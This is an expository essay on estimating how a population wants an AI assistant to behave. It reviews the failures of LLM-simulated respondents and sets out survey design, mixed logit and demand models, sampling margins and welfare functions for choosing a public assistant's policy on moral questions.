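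A completed trade suggests that both sides gained something, so the agents probably moved their owners towards an efficient outcome. The number of trades doesn't show whether they missed better ones. The sample was also small, and the participants were volunteers from a single company who would see each other again at work, which gave them a reason to behave well that strangers in a large market would lack.

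Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market to compare stronger and weaker models. People with a stronger model got better deals, while the instructions they gave their agents, such as to bargain hard, made no clear difference to prices. The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice that they were worse off, so they would have had little reason to complain or switch.

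## Language models as stand-ins for real populations

Some researchers avoid the cost of surveys by asking language models what people want. They describe a person to the model, have it answer as that person would, and repeat this for thousands of people. A demographic persona is a short description, such as age, sex, country and political views. A digital twin is based on data about one real person, often hundreds of survey answers. In a society of agents, many simulated people talk, trade or compete with one another.

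A simulated population can match a real one's average opinion but get individuals' opinions or the structure of their disagreement wrong. For example, say five of the ten people with the shared assistant are young and five are old, and three in each age group like direct replies. A simulation matches the average if any six of its ten people like direct replies, but it matches individuals only if they are the same six. It matches the structure of the disagreement if directness is equally popular among young and old. If all five young people and one old person in the simulation like direct replies, the average is still right, but the disagreement is mainly between the age groups instead of within each one.

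### Personas against simple statistics

In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (July 2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested demographic personas against two large surveys. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, on subjects such as happiness, abortion and confidence in banks. Another 16 came from the World Values Survey and covered 63 countries. For about 100 respondents per question, they gave four language models the person's demographic profile and asked for that person's answer. In a second version, the models gave a probability for each possible answer.

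The researchers also built four simple predictors from half the respondents' answers and tested them on people from the other half. One always gives the most common answer. Another is a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with similar demographics. The other two, logistic regression and a random forest, are standard methods for learning patterns from data. The table shows how often the lookup table and the language models predicted a person's exact answer when they had to give a single one.

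| Predictor | American attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

When the models gave probabilities, the best one tied with the lookup table on the American questions and reached 27.7% on the world values questions. Logistic regression, the strongest predictor of American attitudes, reached 62.2%. Eleven of the 16 values questions use a ten-point scale, where exact matches are rare, but the models did worse even when near misses earned partial credit.

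The models were much better at reproducing the overall split of answers. Chen and colleagues measured the difference between the real and simulated splits on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. When the models gave probabilities, the difference was 0.01 to 0.02 for American attitudes and, for three of the four models, below 0.05 for world values. A researcher who checked only the overall splits would have concluded that the method works.

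The models' largest errors were in the differences between groups, which they exaggerated. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, and the share of people with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. In the models' answers, political views explained up to about 67% of the variation. For attitudes to gender roles, political views explained about 10% of the variation among real people and 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

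These models are no longer the newest, and a stronger one might predict individuals better, just as Llama 70B predicted them better than Llama 8B. But the larger model in each family exaggerated group differences more in every comparison where both gave usable output.

Simulated people can also be asked the same question 150 times, but the consistency of their answers is weak evidence of how firmly real people hold their views. On the American questions, Sonnet changed only 1.1% of its answers between two runs. A researcher who used repeats to separate people who waver from people with firm views would conclude that almost everyone had firm views. Yet Sonnet changed 9.8% of its answers when the researchers merely reversed the order of the options.

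### What exaggerated groups do to a model

Suppose that 60% of younger users and 40% of older users prefer direct replies, and that the two groups are the same size. Age then explains only 4% of the variation in preferences. Now suppose a simulation gives everyone the most common answer in their age group. All the younger users now want direct replies and none of the older ones do, so age explains 100% of the variation, even though the overall share who prefer direct replies is still 50%.

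A developer who relied on this simulation would expect that adjusting the assistant to the user's age would please everyone, a gain of 50 percentage points over giving every user the same reply. The real gain would be 10 points, from 50% of users to 60%.

Predictions about bargaining also become less accurate. In the simulation, each generation is united and the two have opposite demands. In the real population, 40% of each generation agrees with the other's majority, so an alliance across age groups is possible. A model built on the simulated data would leave these people out and could predict a deadlock that the real society would avoid.

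Errors like this were common in the benchmark. When Sonnet gave single answers, the typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times its real size for American attitudes and 2.5 times for world values. Sonnet also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. In 28% of the international cases, it produced a gap of at least 25 percentage points when the real gap was 10 or less. For two of the other models, this happened in up to 41% of cases. The gap between education levels on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people was under 5 points among real people and 74 points in the simulation.

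### Flattened groups and exaggerated gaps

Other researchers have found that language models understate disagreement within demographic groups. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, asked GPT-4 and three Llama models for the views of 395 groups, each a combination of sex, race, education and religion, on abortion and unauthorised immigration. In a 2020 survey of American voters, 40% of these groups were nearly unanimous on abortion, with more than 95% of respondents choosing the same answer. In GPT-4's answers, 80% of the groups were. On immigration, the figure was 30% in the survey and close to 100% for three of the four models. The survey had only about 16 people per group, and a group with one respondent always looks unanimous, so the real groups are probably more divided than the survey figures suggest.

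Li and colleagues propose that models flatten groups because their training rewards correct predictions. Suppose 60% of a group prefers A, and a model answers A with probability q. Its chance of matching a randomly chosen member is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Accuracy is highest when q, the probability of answering A, is 1. Always answering A is right 60% of the time, while reproducing the true 60/40 split is right only 52% of the time. Predicting individuals as accurately as possible therefore misrepresents the spread of opinion. The researchers did not test whether training causes the flattening, but the calculation shows how one habit can produce both errors.

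| | Real share preferring A in two groups | Share if everyone gives their group's most common answer | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majorities disagree | 60% and 40% | 100% and 0% | Grows from 20 to 100 points |
| Majorities agree | 80% and 60% | 100% and 100% | Shrinks from 20 points to 0 |

Disagreement within the groups disappears in both rows. The difference between the groups grows if their majorities disagree and vanishes if they agree. Flattening also makes a group label look more informative, even when the group averages are correct, because other factors have less variation left to explain. But this cannot fully explain the benchmark's results, because the gaps between the groups also grew.

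Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4's answers changed with how much detail they used to describe people. When they specified sex, race and education, its main answer was that abortion should always be a woman's choice. When they added religion, its main answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Adding up the detailed groups therefore gives a different result from asking about the whole population, which can't happen in a real survey. A modeller who uses such data has to choose between contradictory simulated populations.

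### Twins with five hundred answers

Giving a model data on someone's personality and past choices might prevent stereotyping, since the model could rely less on their age or politics. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this with Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. The researchers registered plans in advance for 19 new experiments on subjects such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. The experiments measured 164 outcomes, and 1,784 of these people took part. The language model GPT-4.1, acting as each person's digital twin, then answered the same questions.

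| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means that a twin's answer was on average about a quarter of the scale away from the person's. Correlation measures how well the twins reproduce who scores higher than whom, with 1 as a perfect match. Compared with using demographics alone, adding hundreds of answers improved the correlation but made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy. Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. If two people answer 2 and 4, guesses of 3 and 3 are each one point off, and so are guesses of 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the people in the right order.

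The twins' answers also varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. That weakens the evidence for the sign estimator, because its main test used twins who disagreed little. In one experiment, on fees and surcharges, the twins varied less than people in what they considered fair (flattening) but exaggerated how much liberals support price regulation (stereotyping).

Some of the errors are directly relevant to alignment. The twins rated hiring algorithms as more acceptable, and targeted online advertising as less intrusive, than the people they represented did. A developer who used them to measure opposition to AI could underestimate it. The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics, so they would be least reliable for some of the minorities that a model of a divided society needs to include.

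Part of the difficulty is that people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues gave the same personal data to a conventional statistical model and trained it on up to 650 people's answers to each new question, but the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers stayed below 0.29. The twins matched the correlation of a conventional model trained on about 180 people's answers, without using any answers to the new question. This is an advantage when nobody has asked the question before.

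### Better results from a German survey

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much better results with the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households for decades. They built twins of 500 people in 60 ways, using three openly available models. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.590, about three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' experiments. The average spread of the twins' answers was between 0.88 and 1.07 times that of the people's, depending on the model. Digital twins can therefore avoid too narrow a spread.

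Kinzinger and Hartmann's test was easier in one important way than that of Peng and colleagues, who tested their twins on entirely new experiments. Kinzinger and Hartmann randomly split the questions in a single survey, using 728 to build the twins and 183 to test them, so the twins had usually seen answers on closely related subjects. Only about 4% of the German test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, while many more were about work, housing or migration. Knowing someone's job and household helps a lot in predicting their other circumstances, but perhaps less in predicting how they want an AI system to behave. The average spread can also be close to 1 even if some questions have too much variation and others too little.

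Giving a model more detail about a person does not always make it more accurate. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, compared simple and elaborate personas in marketing tasks. Personas with only an age and a gender gave 61.8% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles written by a machine and 50.7% for those written by experts. Adding attributes also reduced the average distance between one model's internal representations of different personas by about 60%. In the German study, by contrast, more information improved both accuracy and correlation. The likely reason is that the German twins received more of a real person's own answers, while the customer profiles added detail to an imagined type of customer.

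### Agents that lose their assigned values

A society of agents with measured values would seem to offer what Miller asked for. In September 2026, Atif, Saha and Choudhury came close to this design in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*. They gave language-model agents the profiles of about 1,200 participants in the World Values Survey, each with demographic details and a high, medium or low position on the same two dimensions of values that the YouGov survey used. In about 3,900 conversations, pairs of agents debated subjects such as water limits for farmers and AI in recruitment. The agents kept a memory of earlier conversations, and another language model judged which values each agent expressed.

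Many agents never expressed the values in their profile. Under a strict test that required a clear leaning in the assigned direction, 44% of GPT-4o's agents passed in their first two conversations, along with 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 32% of those run by Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model. When balanced views also counted, the figures rose to 53%, 48% and 37%. Atif and colleagues treat the percentages as approximate because values are hard to judge from a conversation.

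After this poor start, the agents' values changed little. Under the strict test, between 2% and 6% of agents drifted. The figure is so low partly because the method compared an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which included those two. The average agent had only about six conversations.

The resulting society differed greatly from the real one. People with balanced positions on both dimensions made up 20% of the original profiles but only 7% to 13% of the final society, depending on the model. The share with both traditional and survival values rose from 10% to between 18% and 39%. Because the simulated society had lost many of its moderates, its agents could hardly show how a real population reaches a compromise.

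Demographic details seem to have been part of the problem. When the researchers removed them and gave agents only their values, the strict pass rate rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. The 82 agents in this test were spread evenly across the combinations of values, so some of the improvement may be due to a smaller share of moderates. Telling agents to be persuasive multiplied their odds of failing by three to five. This is a serious weakness for simulating politics or bargaining, where people spend much of their time trying to persuade one another.

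The debates also had no consequences for the agents. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had twenty-five agents work in shared factories, where they needed resources each day to survive and could help or attack one another. The researchers chose the society's values instead of estimating them from people. The population quickly collapsed when they removed benevolence from every agent. When they varied the share of agents without benevolence, the outcome changed abruptly once about a quarter of the agents lacked it.

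This is a toy model, even though its agents speak fluently. Still, it shows why the preference distribution has to be accurate when a society is near a tipping point. If 20% of the real members lack benevolence but 30% of the simulated ones do, the simulation may predict collapse for a society that would survive.

### Pilot studies and stress tests

Simulations can reproduce some collective patterns, such as segregation in Schelling's checkerboard model, without modelling individuals accurately. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, therefore defend using simulations to explore general patterns and suggest hypotheses. If a simulation has the right average but too little variety, they would accept qualitative claims about the group, but not exact proportions or explanations of what one agent did. If the average is also wrong, they see little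 basis for conclusions about real people.

Other questions can't be answered without variety in the simulated population. Suppose three equal groups rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so every option loses to another in a majority vote. A simulation that gives all three groups the same ranking would miss this cycle. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that 14 compared their results with human data or published findings. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variety, and most of those nine found too little.

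Within these limits, simulated people are useful for preparing a real survey. They can expose confusing questions, and their fairly accurate totals may help researchers guess which topics will divide opinion. Researchers can also use them to stress-test a voting rule or a method of combining feedback. A failure in such a test is more informative than a success, because exaggerated differences between demographic groups make the simulated population unrealistically easy to serve for any method that sorts people by demographics.

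Chen and colleagues set stricter conditions for using simulated answers in real decisions, including policy. An analyst should first test the simulation on human answers that were not used to build it, and compare it with simple statistical predictors. The analyst should report results for individuals and totals separately, measure how much the simulation exaggerates group differences, and check whether the error would change the decision. The evaluation should also count unusable output, since Llama 8B failed to give valid probabilities 85% of the time on world values. Analysts should not assume that a larger model is safer, or that a good result extends to a population or subject the test did not cover.

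These conditions are hard to meet for new questions about AI. For example, a government might want to know whether people would let an assistant report a suspected crime without asking its user. It would have to ask some people directly, because old surveys about banks or abortion and Community Alignment's chatbot comparisons could not validate a simulation of their answers. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the twins' error in estimating an average was about as large as that from asking ten randomly chosen people, so a random sample of a hundred would usually give a better estimate.

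## How a realistic model could be built and tested

Suppose a country of 50 million adults plans a public AI assistant, and officials must decide how it should answer contested moral questions, such as whether assisted dying is wrong or whether people should stop eating meat. They are considering three policies: the assistant could give a verdict with reasons, summarize the main positions, or ask what matters to the user before it answers. Anyone who dislikes the result can use a private assistant instead.

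This is feasible because it is a much smaller problem than the one Miller posed. Like the older models of kidney exchange and food donations, it concerns a single type of decision.

### Whom to ask, and what

The officials must first define the population. Suppose they choose all adult residents, including people who have never used a chatbot, since the assistant may affect them through a relative or doctor who acts on its advice. Researchers then draw names at random from the population register. This produces a probability sample, where everyone's chance of selection is known. A panel of online volunteers can match the country's age and gender mix, but nobody knows how likely each resident was to join it.

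*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a position paper by Xu, Santosh and Plank, compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey. It cites an analysis which found that the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. Among other things, the paper recommends correcting the sample afterwards with weights. If 70% of respondents have a degree but only 35% of adults do, each graduate's answers count half (35/70) and everybody else's count about 2.2 times (65/30). Weights can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as a distrust of AI that leads some people to throw the invitation away.

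The researchers write response options that vary in six features: whether the response gives a verdict, asks the user a question, offers religious reasons, describes effects on other people, states the law, and is longer than a few sentences. They mix the features deliberately, for the same reason that Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling. Simulated respondents can help find confusing wording before the real survey starts.

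Each person compares 20 pairs of responses and may answer "neither". Four of the pairs are repeats, to show how consistently the person answers. To measure the strength of their preferences, participants also state how many seconds they would wait to get the response they prefer instead of the other one. They sometimes have to wait that long, because people could easily exaggerate if the wait were always hypothetical.

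The wording of the question also matters. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), the AI voice that listeners judged more human was not always the one they preferred in conversation. Similarly, people may want one answer for themselves but think a public assistant should give everyone a different one. The survey should ask a random half of the sample which answer they want for themselves, and the other half which answer a public assistant should give everyone.

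### Tastes that vary continuously

The simplest useful model gives each person a weight for every feature. If x_A1 to x_A6 describe response A, its utility for person i is

uᵢ(A) = wᵢ₁x_A1 + wᵢ₂x_A2 + … + wᵢ₆x_A6

and the chance of picking A over B follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Instead of sorting people into groups, the model assumes that their weights come from a distribution f(w), which describes how common each set of weights is. The chance of seeing all 20 of a person's answers is then

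∫ P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × … × P(answer 20 | w) × f(w) dw

The modeller calculates how likely the 20 answers would be from a person with a given set of weights, then averages that probability over all possible sets, in proportion to how common each set is. Fitting the model means finding the distribution of weights that makes the recorded answers most likely. Economists call this a mixed logit model.

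All 20 answers are inside the same integral because one person gave them. This lets the model use the links between that person's answers, which an anonymous dataset loses.

Imai and colleagues used a mixed logit model for alignment data but let only the strength of preferences vary, which uses little of the method's flexibility. They cite a theorem by the economists Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train that, under mild conditions, mixed logit models can approximate any random utility model (one in which people choose the option with the highest utility, and utility is partly random) as closely as desired. This flexibility depends on the shape of f. A single bell curve in six dimensions takes 27 numbers: six averages, six spreads and 15 correlations. It has only one peak, so it cannot represent two firm camps. A mixture of two bell curves can, but it takes 55 numbers. The researchers should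 fit both and see which better predicts the choices of people left out of the fitting.

Software for simpler versions is already available. The speech study used an ordinary statistical package to fit a Bradley-Terry model that allowed preferences for each voice to vary by listener. The model also accounted for a listener's habit of favouring the first or second clip, which could otherwise be mistaken for a preference between voices.

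If the researchers don't know which features matter, they can learn them from raters' choices. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to turn each response into a list of numerical features that is the same for all raters, while each rater had their own weights on those features. For a new rater, only the weights need to be estimated.

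They tested this on 500 simulated people whose answers had not been used in training. Each person liked or disliked 13 features that the model had to discover. Given ten answers per person, the model predicted about 70% of the remaining choices correctly. When the researchers learned the features without tracking who had given which answer, adjusting the weights afterwards brought almost no improvement over using one set of scores for everybody. Real people are less consistent than these simulated ones, so the 70% result does not predict how well the model would do in a human survey.

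Once the distribution is known, we can learn something about an individual from even a few answers. *Undertone* (2026) predicts how much a person will like an image by starting from the average rater and moving towards the person's own ratings, mostly in directions in which other people are known to differ. Suppose the average weight on verdicts is 1, with a variance of 1. Someone's four answers suggest a weight of 3, but each answer has a noise variance of 4. The best estimate of their weight is then 2, halfway between 1 and 3. If 36 such answers suggested a weight of 3, the best estimate would be 2.8.

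### Twenty thousand people or four thousand

For an evenly split question, the 95% margin of error is 0.98/√n, where n is the number of people. With 400 people it is 4.9 percentage points. If the smallest group the officials want to describe is 2% of the population, a simple random sample needs about 20,000 people to include 400 of its members. If each person answers 20 questions, the total is 400,000 comparisons, which is more than Community Alignment contains.

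Oversampling greatly reduces this. Suppose the register divides the population into ten groups, one with 2% of adults and nine with about 10.9% each. The researchers draw 400 people from every group, then weight each group by its share of the population when they calculate national figures.

| Design | People | Comparisons | Margin, smallest group | Margin, whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 20,000 | 400,000 | 4.9 points | 0.7 points |
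| 400 from each of ten groups | 4,000 | 80,000 | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Simple random sample | 4,000 | 80,000 | 11 points | 1.5 points |

The second design measures the small group as well as the first does, with a fifth of the comparisons. Its national figure is less precise, but 1.6 points is good enough for most decisions. If the register doesn't list the trait, as with religion in many countries, researchers still have to contact about 20,000 people to find 400 members. Most of those contacted would answer only one screening question.

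The margins of error apply to a single question that everyone answers. If the survey draws its pairs evenly from a pool of 60, each pair gets only about 133 answers from a group of 400, and the margin grows to 8.5 percentage points. The model compensates by estimating the effect of a feature from every pair that contains it, provided people's preference for verdicts is similar across topics.

Asking each person more questions is a poor substitute for asking more people. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error in the population. The bound shrinks towards zero as the number of raters grows, but levels off if only the number of questions per rater grows. Suppose three fifths of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between people and the rest from inconsistency in each person's answers. Asking 400 people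 20 questions each, instead of one, reduces the margin of error for the average answer from 4.9 points to 3.9. Asking 8,000 people one question each yields the same number of answers but reduces the margin to 1.1 points.

Based on the bound alone, it is best to ask each person a single question, but single answers don't reveal the distribution of preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify it under mild structural conditions. Twenty questions per person is therefore generous, and a team with a fixed budget might do better with 8,000 people and ten questions each.

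### Spending a feedback budget where it helps most

The survey measures the population, but training an assistant to serve individuals takes many more labels. In October 2026 Ding and colleagues published a method for deciding which human answers to buy. An AI model first guesses every person's answer to every comparison, and the developer can afford to replace only some of the guesses. A person's supervision utility U is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that stand for them. The method looks for the purchases that maximise

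w₁h(U₁) + w₂h(U₂) + … + w_N h(U_N), where h(U) = (U + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

The weights w give priority to people who matter most for the application. The number ρ sets how much extra attention goes to people whose preferences the labels represent badly. When ρ is 1 they get none, and lower values give them more. The procedure has four steps:

1. The first model gives a probability for each answer.
2. Three other language models do the same, and their average stands in for the truth. If the first model says 90% and the others average 50%, the expected squared error is 0.41. If the others also say 90%, it is 0.09.
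3. For each possible purchase, the method multiplies the expected error by the person's priority weight and by (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1). This approximates the gain in welfare.
4. The developer buys the answer with the largest gain, updates that person's U, and repeats until the money runs out.

With ρ at −5, the same improvement counts 56% more for someone whose U is 0.8 than for someone at 0.9. As the labels for the person at 0.8 improve, this advantage shrinks and more of the budget is spent on others. Ding and colleagues prove that buying one answer at a time in this way gives the best possible total if the models' estimates are taken as given.

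In the four main tests, average supervision utility was about 82% with no human answers. Collecting a fifth of the answers at random raised it to about 85%, and the new method raised it to about 90%. When ρ was 1 and a chosen tenth of the people were given priority through double weight, more than a third of the budget went to them. Their scores rose by nine or ten points, but the average and the scores of the worst-represented people fell.

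The people in these tests were synthetic personas, and the "human" answers were labels already in the dataset. If the method were used with real people and all four models shared the same wrong idea about a small religious community, the models would agree with one another, the expected error would look low, and nobody would ask the community's members. The purchased answers also come disproportionately from cases where the models disagree, so they are a biased guide to public opinion. The budget should therefore go first to a random sample, and this method should direct only what is left.

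### The assistants people could switch to

To predict who would abandon the public assistant, the model has to describe the private assistants. Researchers can send each of them the same moral questions many times and record features of its answers, such as how often it gives a verdict or cites religion. They can also offer it choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fitted a logit model to a language model's choices in dilemmas and calculated how much it would pay for a feature. For example, if a view adds 0.6 to an option's score and each extra dollar subtracts 0.02, the view is worth $30. The same framework can describe both people and AI systems, because *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that a language model's choices from a menu have an exact random utility form.

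Users' switching is a standard problem in the economics of demand. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, estimated demand and costs in the American car industry from widely available sales and consumer data. In models of this family, as *Conditional-Moment Estimation and Inference in the BLP Model* (2026) sets out, buyers have varying tastes and the market share of product j is

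the population average of e^(vᵢⱼ) / (1 + e^(vᵢ₁) + … + e^(vᵢ_J))

where vᵢⱼ is person i's utility for product j, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. Three decades later, *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026) still describes the model as one of the most widely used of its kind.

A model's predictions change when it allows users' tastes to vary. Suppose two blunt assistants and one gentle one each have a third of users, and one of the blunt ones closes. A logit model in which everyone has the same tastes predicts that the closed assistant's users will split evenly between the remaining two. But if people who like bluntness never choose the gentle assistant, all of them move to the other blunt one, which ends up with two thirds of the market.

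Total market shares may not show which of these is right. *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 2004) used data on new-car buyers' second choices, then predicted industry changes that were not in the data. A survey could likewise ask people what they would use if their usual AI assistant disappeared.

According to the inattention study, buyers may also not look closely at what they are buying. This seems likely for AI too, because people with weaker agents in Anthropic's market experiment did not notice their disadvantage. A model that assumes everyone knows how each assistant answers moral questions would therefore predict too much switching between assistants.

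### From tastes to outcomes

Tax-benefit microsimulation is a practical way to calculate the results. To study a proposed reform, analysts take a representative survey of real households, calculate each household's taxes and benefits under the old and new rules, and weight the results to represent the whole country. EUROMOD does this for the countries of the European Union. The analysts don't have to decide in advance which groups matter, because harm to a group such as widowed tenants with part-time jobs will appear in the results for those households. The simplest versions assume that nobody changes their behaviour, so they give only the immediate effect.

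The model of the public assistant can work in the same way. For each of the 4,000 people in the sample, the computer draws weights that fit their answers, calculates their utility under each of the three policies, and works out which assistant they would use. The private companies then respond, and the computer repeats the calculation until no company gains by changing its policy.

A small example shows why this last step matters. Suppose companies care only about getting as many users as possible, and each offers one version of its assistant. 60% of people want verdicts and 40% want overviews. With two companies, both offer verdicts and get half the users each, because a company that switched to overviews would get only 40%. With three, each would get a third of the users by offering verdicts, so one gains by switching to overviews, which gives the minority what it wants. In general, such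 a minority gets its own assistant only if its share of users exceeds one divided by the number of companies. A group of 2% would need more than fifty companies, or one company that personalises its assistant.

Companies also have other goals, which an assistant's answers don't reveal. Berry and colleagues inferred car makers' costs by assuming that the observed market was in equilibrium. AI companies change their products so often that this assumption is doubtful for assistants. It is safer to run the model under several possible goals and report how much the results depend on them.

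### Testing it on other people and at a later date

Before fitting anything, the researchers set aside 800 of the 4,000 people at random. Those 800 must not influence the distribution, the choice of features or any other setting. *Undertone* follows this rule with its test raters. For each of the 800, the model is given ten answers and predicts the other ten. It has to outperform three simple baselines: one set of weights for everyone, a table of answers by age and education, and a two-group model.

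Researchers can use the repeated questions to estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach. If people give the same answer to a repeat 80% of the time, no model can correctly predict more than about 89% of their choices, because (1 + √(2 × 0.8 − 1)) / 2 is 0.887. A model that gets 75% right is therefore closer to the best possible accuracy than it first appears.

Six months later, the researchers survey 1,000 of the original participants and 1,000 new ones. If both groups differ from the first survey in the same way, opinion has probably changed. If only the original participants differ, taking part may have changed their answers. Using the assistant may also change people's views, so the timing of its launch matters.

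The hardest test is predicting how users will behave. The researchers could publish a forecast of how many users will leave, complain or switch the feature off, and the officials could then introduce the verdict policy in a few randomly chosen districts. None of the models in this literature has passed a test like this with a deployed assistant.

### When one average household was enough

Macroeconomists have studied for decades whether modeling a realistic population is worth the added complexity. Most of their models once had a single representative household. In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith built one with many households that differed in income and wealth. Total consumption, investment and output behaved much as they did with one household, and average wealth was nearly all one needed to know about the distribution of wealth to predict them. Most of the wealth in the model belonged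 to households that would save a similar share of any extra dollar, so which of them received it had little effect on the totals.

Later work found that this depends on how many households have almost no wealth. Krueger, Mitman and Perri (2016), in *Macroeconomics and Household Heterogeneity*, matched their model to American data from 2006, when the bottom 40% of households had no net worth but accounted for close to a quarter of consumption. With no savings to fall back on, such households cut spending sharply as soon as the risk of unemployment rises. According to their VoxEU summary, a severe recession reduced consumption by half a percentage point more than in an economy with little inequality. The average welfare loss was 2.2% of lifetime consumption instead of 1.6%.

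*When Inequality Matters for Macro and Macro Matters for Inequality* (Ahn, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) added households with substantial assets they can't easily sell. Average wealth was then no longer a sufficient summary of the wealth distribution, and total consumption responded differently to shocks. The paper also weakened the argument that such models take too much computing time. Its method solved the Krusell-Smith model in about a quarter of a second, while the fastest of five earlier methods took around seven minutes.

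But a model with only two groups may still capture much of what matters. Debortoli and Galí (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Income Risk and Aggregate Fluctuations*, found that income risk has two effects on total consumption that largely cancel out, unless many households have reached their borrowing limit. In *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations*, they argue that a well-calibrated model with two types of household reproduces the totals of a full model reasonably well. Debortoli and Galí (2025) add that full models are hard to solve and can obscure the mechanism, which limits their use in policy institutions.

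The two types differ in whether they can smooth their spending, and this difference drives the result. A two-group model of users should likewise split them by a difference that drives its result, such as whether a verdict would make someone abandon the assistant, and not by age or region out of habit.

### Does realism change the recommendation?

The public assistant model has its own version of the Krusell-Smith result. When utility is a weighted sum of features, the average welfare from a response depends only on the average weights. Once those averages are known, an official who wants one reply for everybody and cares only about average welfare can ignore how much people disagree. The distribution of weights is still useful for estimating the averages, because estimates from pooled comparisons can be wrong.

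This stops being true when there is a threshold. Suppose a refusal is worth 0 to everyone, and the officials want the highest average welfare as long as no more than 5% of people would have preferred a refusal. An overview is worth 1.8 on average, and almost nobody rates it below 0. A verdict is worth 3 on average to 60% of people and 1 to the other 40%. A two-group model treats everyone in a group as identical, while the last column of the table assumes that ratings within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

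| | Average utility of a verdict | Below 0, two-group model | Below 0, full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 3 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 40% of people | 1 | 0% | 15.9% |
| Whole population | 2.2 | 0% | 6.4% |

Verdicts are the best choice under the two-group model, but overviews are best under the full distribution because 6.4% of people would rather have had a refusal. Somebody has to measure the standard deviation, since the two results differ only if it is above about 0.87.

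This suggests a test of whether realism is worth its cost. The researchers fit both models to the same answers and note which policy scores best in each. They then use the full distribution to calculate the loss from choosing the two-group model's policy. To allow for chance, they repeat this on many random resamples of the participants. If the best policy is nearly always the same in both models, or the loss is tiny when it differs, the officials can use the simpler model and spend the money elsewhere.

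A pilot with perhaps 1,000 people could settle whether realism matters before anyone pays for the full study of 4,000. The answer will differ between decisions. Realism is most likely to matter when people can leave, form alliances or fall below a guaranteed minimum, and when the assistant adapts to each user.

### Choices that data cannot settle

Even a perfect survey would leave the officials to decide whose preferences count, how to compare utilities between people, how much weight to give minorities, and whether to judge a policy by people's chances or by the results.

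The choice of population can reverse a survey's result. If the 20% of residents who want verdicts from the assistant ask half of all its questions, support for verdicts is 20% counted by resident and 50% counted by question. Training on user feedback comes closer to counting by question. It is also unclear how to treat preferences about what the assistant tells other people. For example, some residents may want it never to defend assisted dying to anyone. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these external preferences and argued against counting them, but leaving them out would ignore something many people care about deeply.

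Comparing different people's utilities requires a common scale, which choices alone don't provide. In a logit model, someone who answers very consistently looks the same as someone with strong preferences. Waiting times give a scale in seconds, but a minute matters more to a busy parent than to someone with a free afternoon. Another method rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, which assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Suppose 60% of people prefer a verdict to an overview by 1 point, and 40% prefer the overview by 2 points. Overviews win by 0.8 to 0.6 on the original scale, but verdicts win by 0.6 to 0.4 after rescaling.

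For minorities, economists often use a family of welfare measures with one adjustable number. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of when AI tools should ask users for more information before responding, uses such a family. If a stands for aversion to inequality, a common form is the population average of

u^(1 − a) / (1 − a)

At a = 0 this is average welfare. As a approaches 1 it ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's utilities, known as Nash welfare, and as a grows without limit only the worst-off person counts. Suppose a verdict gives 98% of people a utility of 7 and the other 2% a utility of 1, while an overview gives everyone 6. The verdict scores higher on both average welfare and Nash welfare, and the overview scores higher only when a is above about 2.3. A survey can measure what people think of that threshold, but it cannot show that 2.3 is too high or too low.

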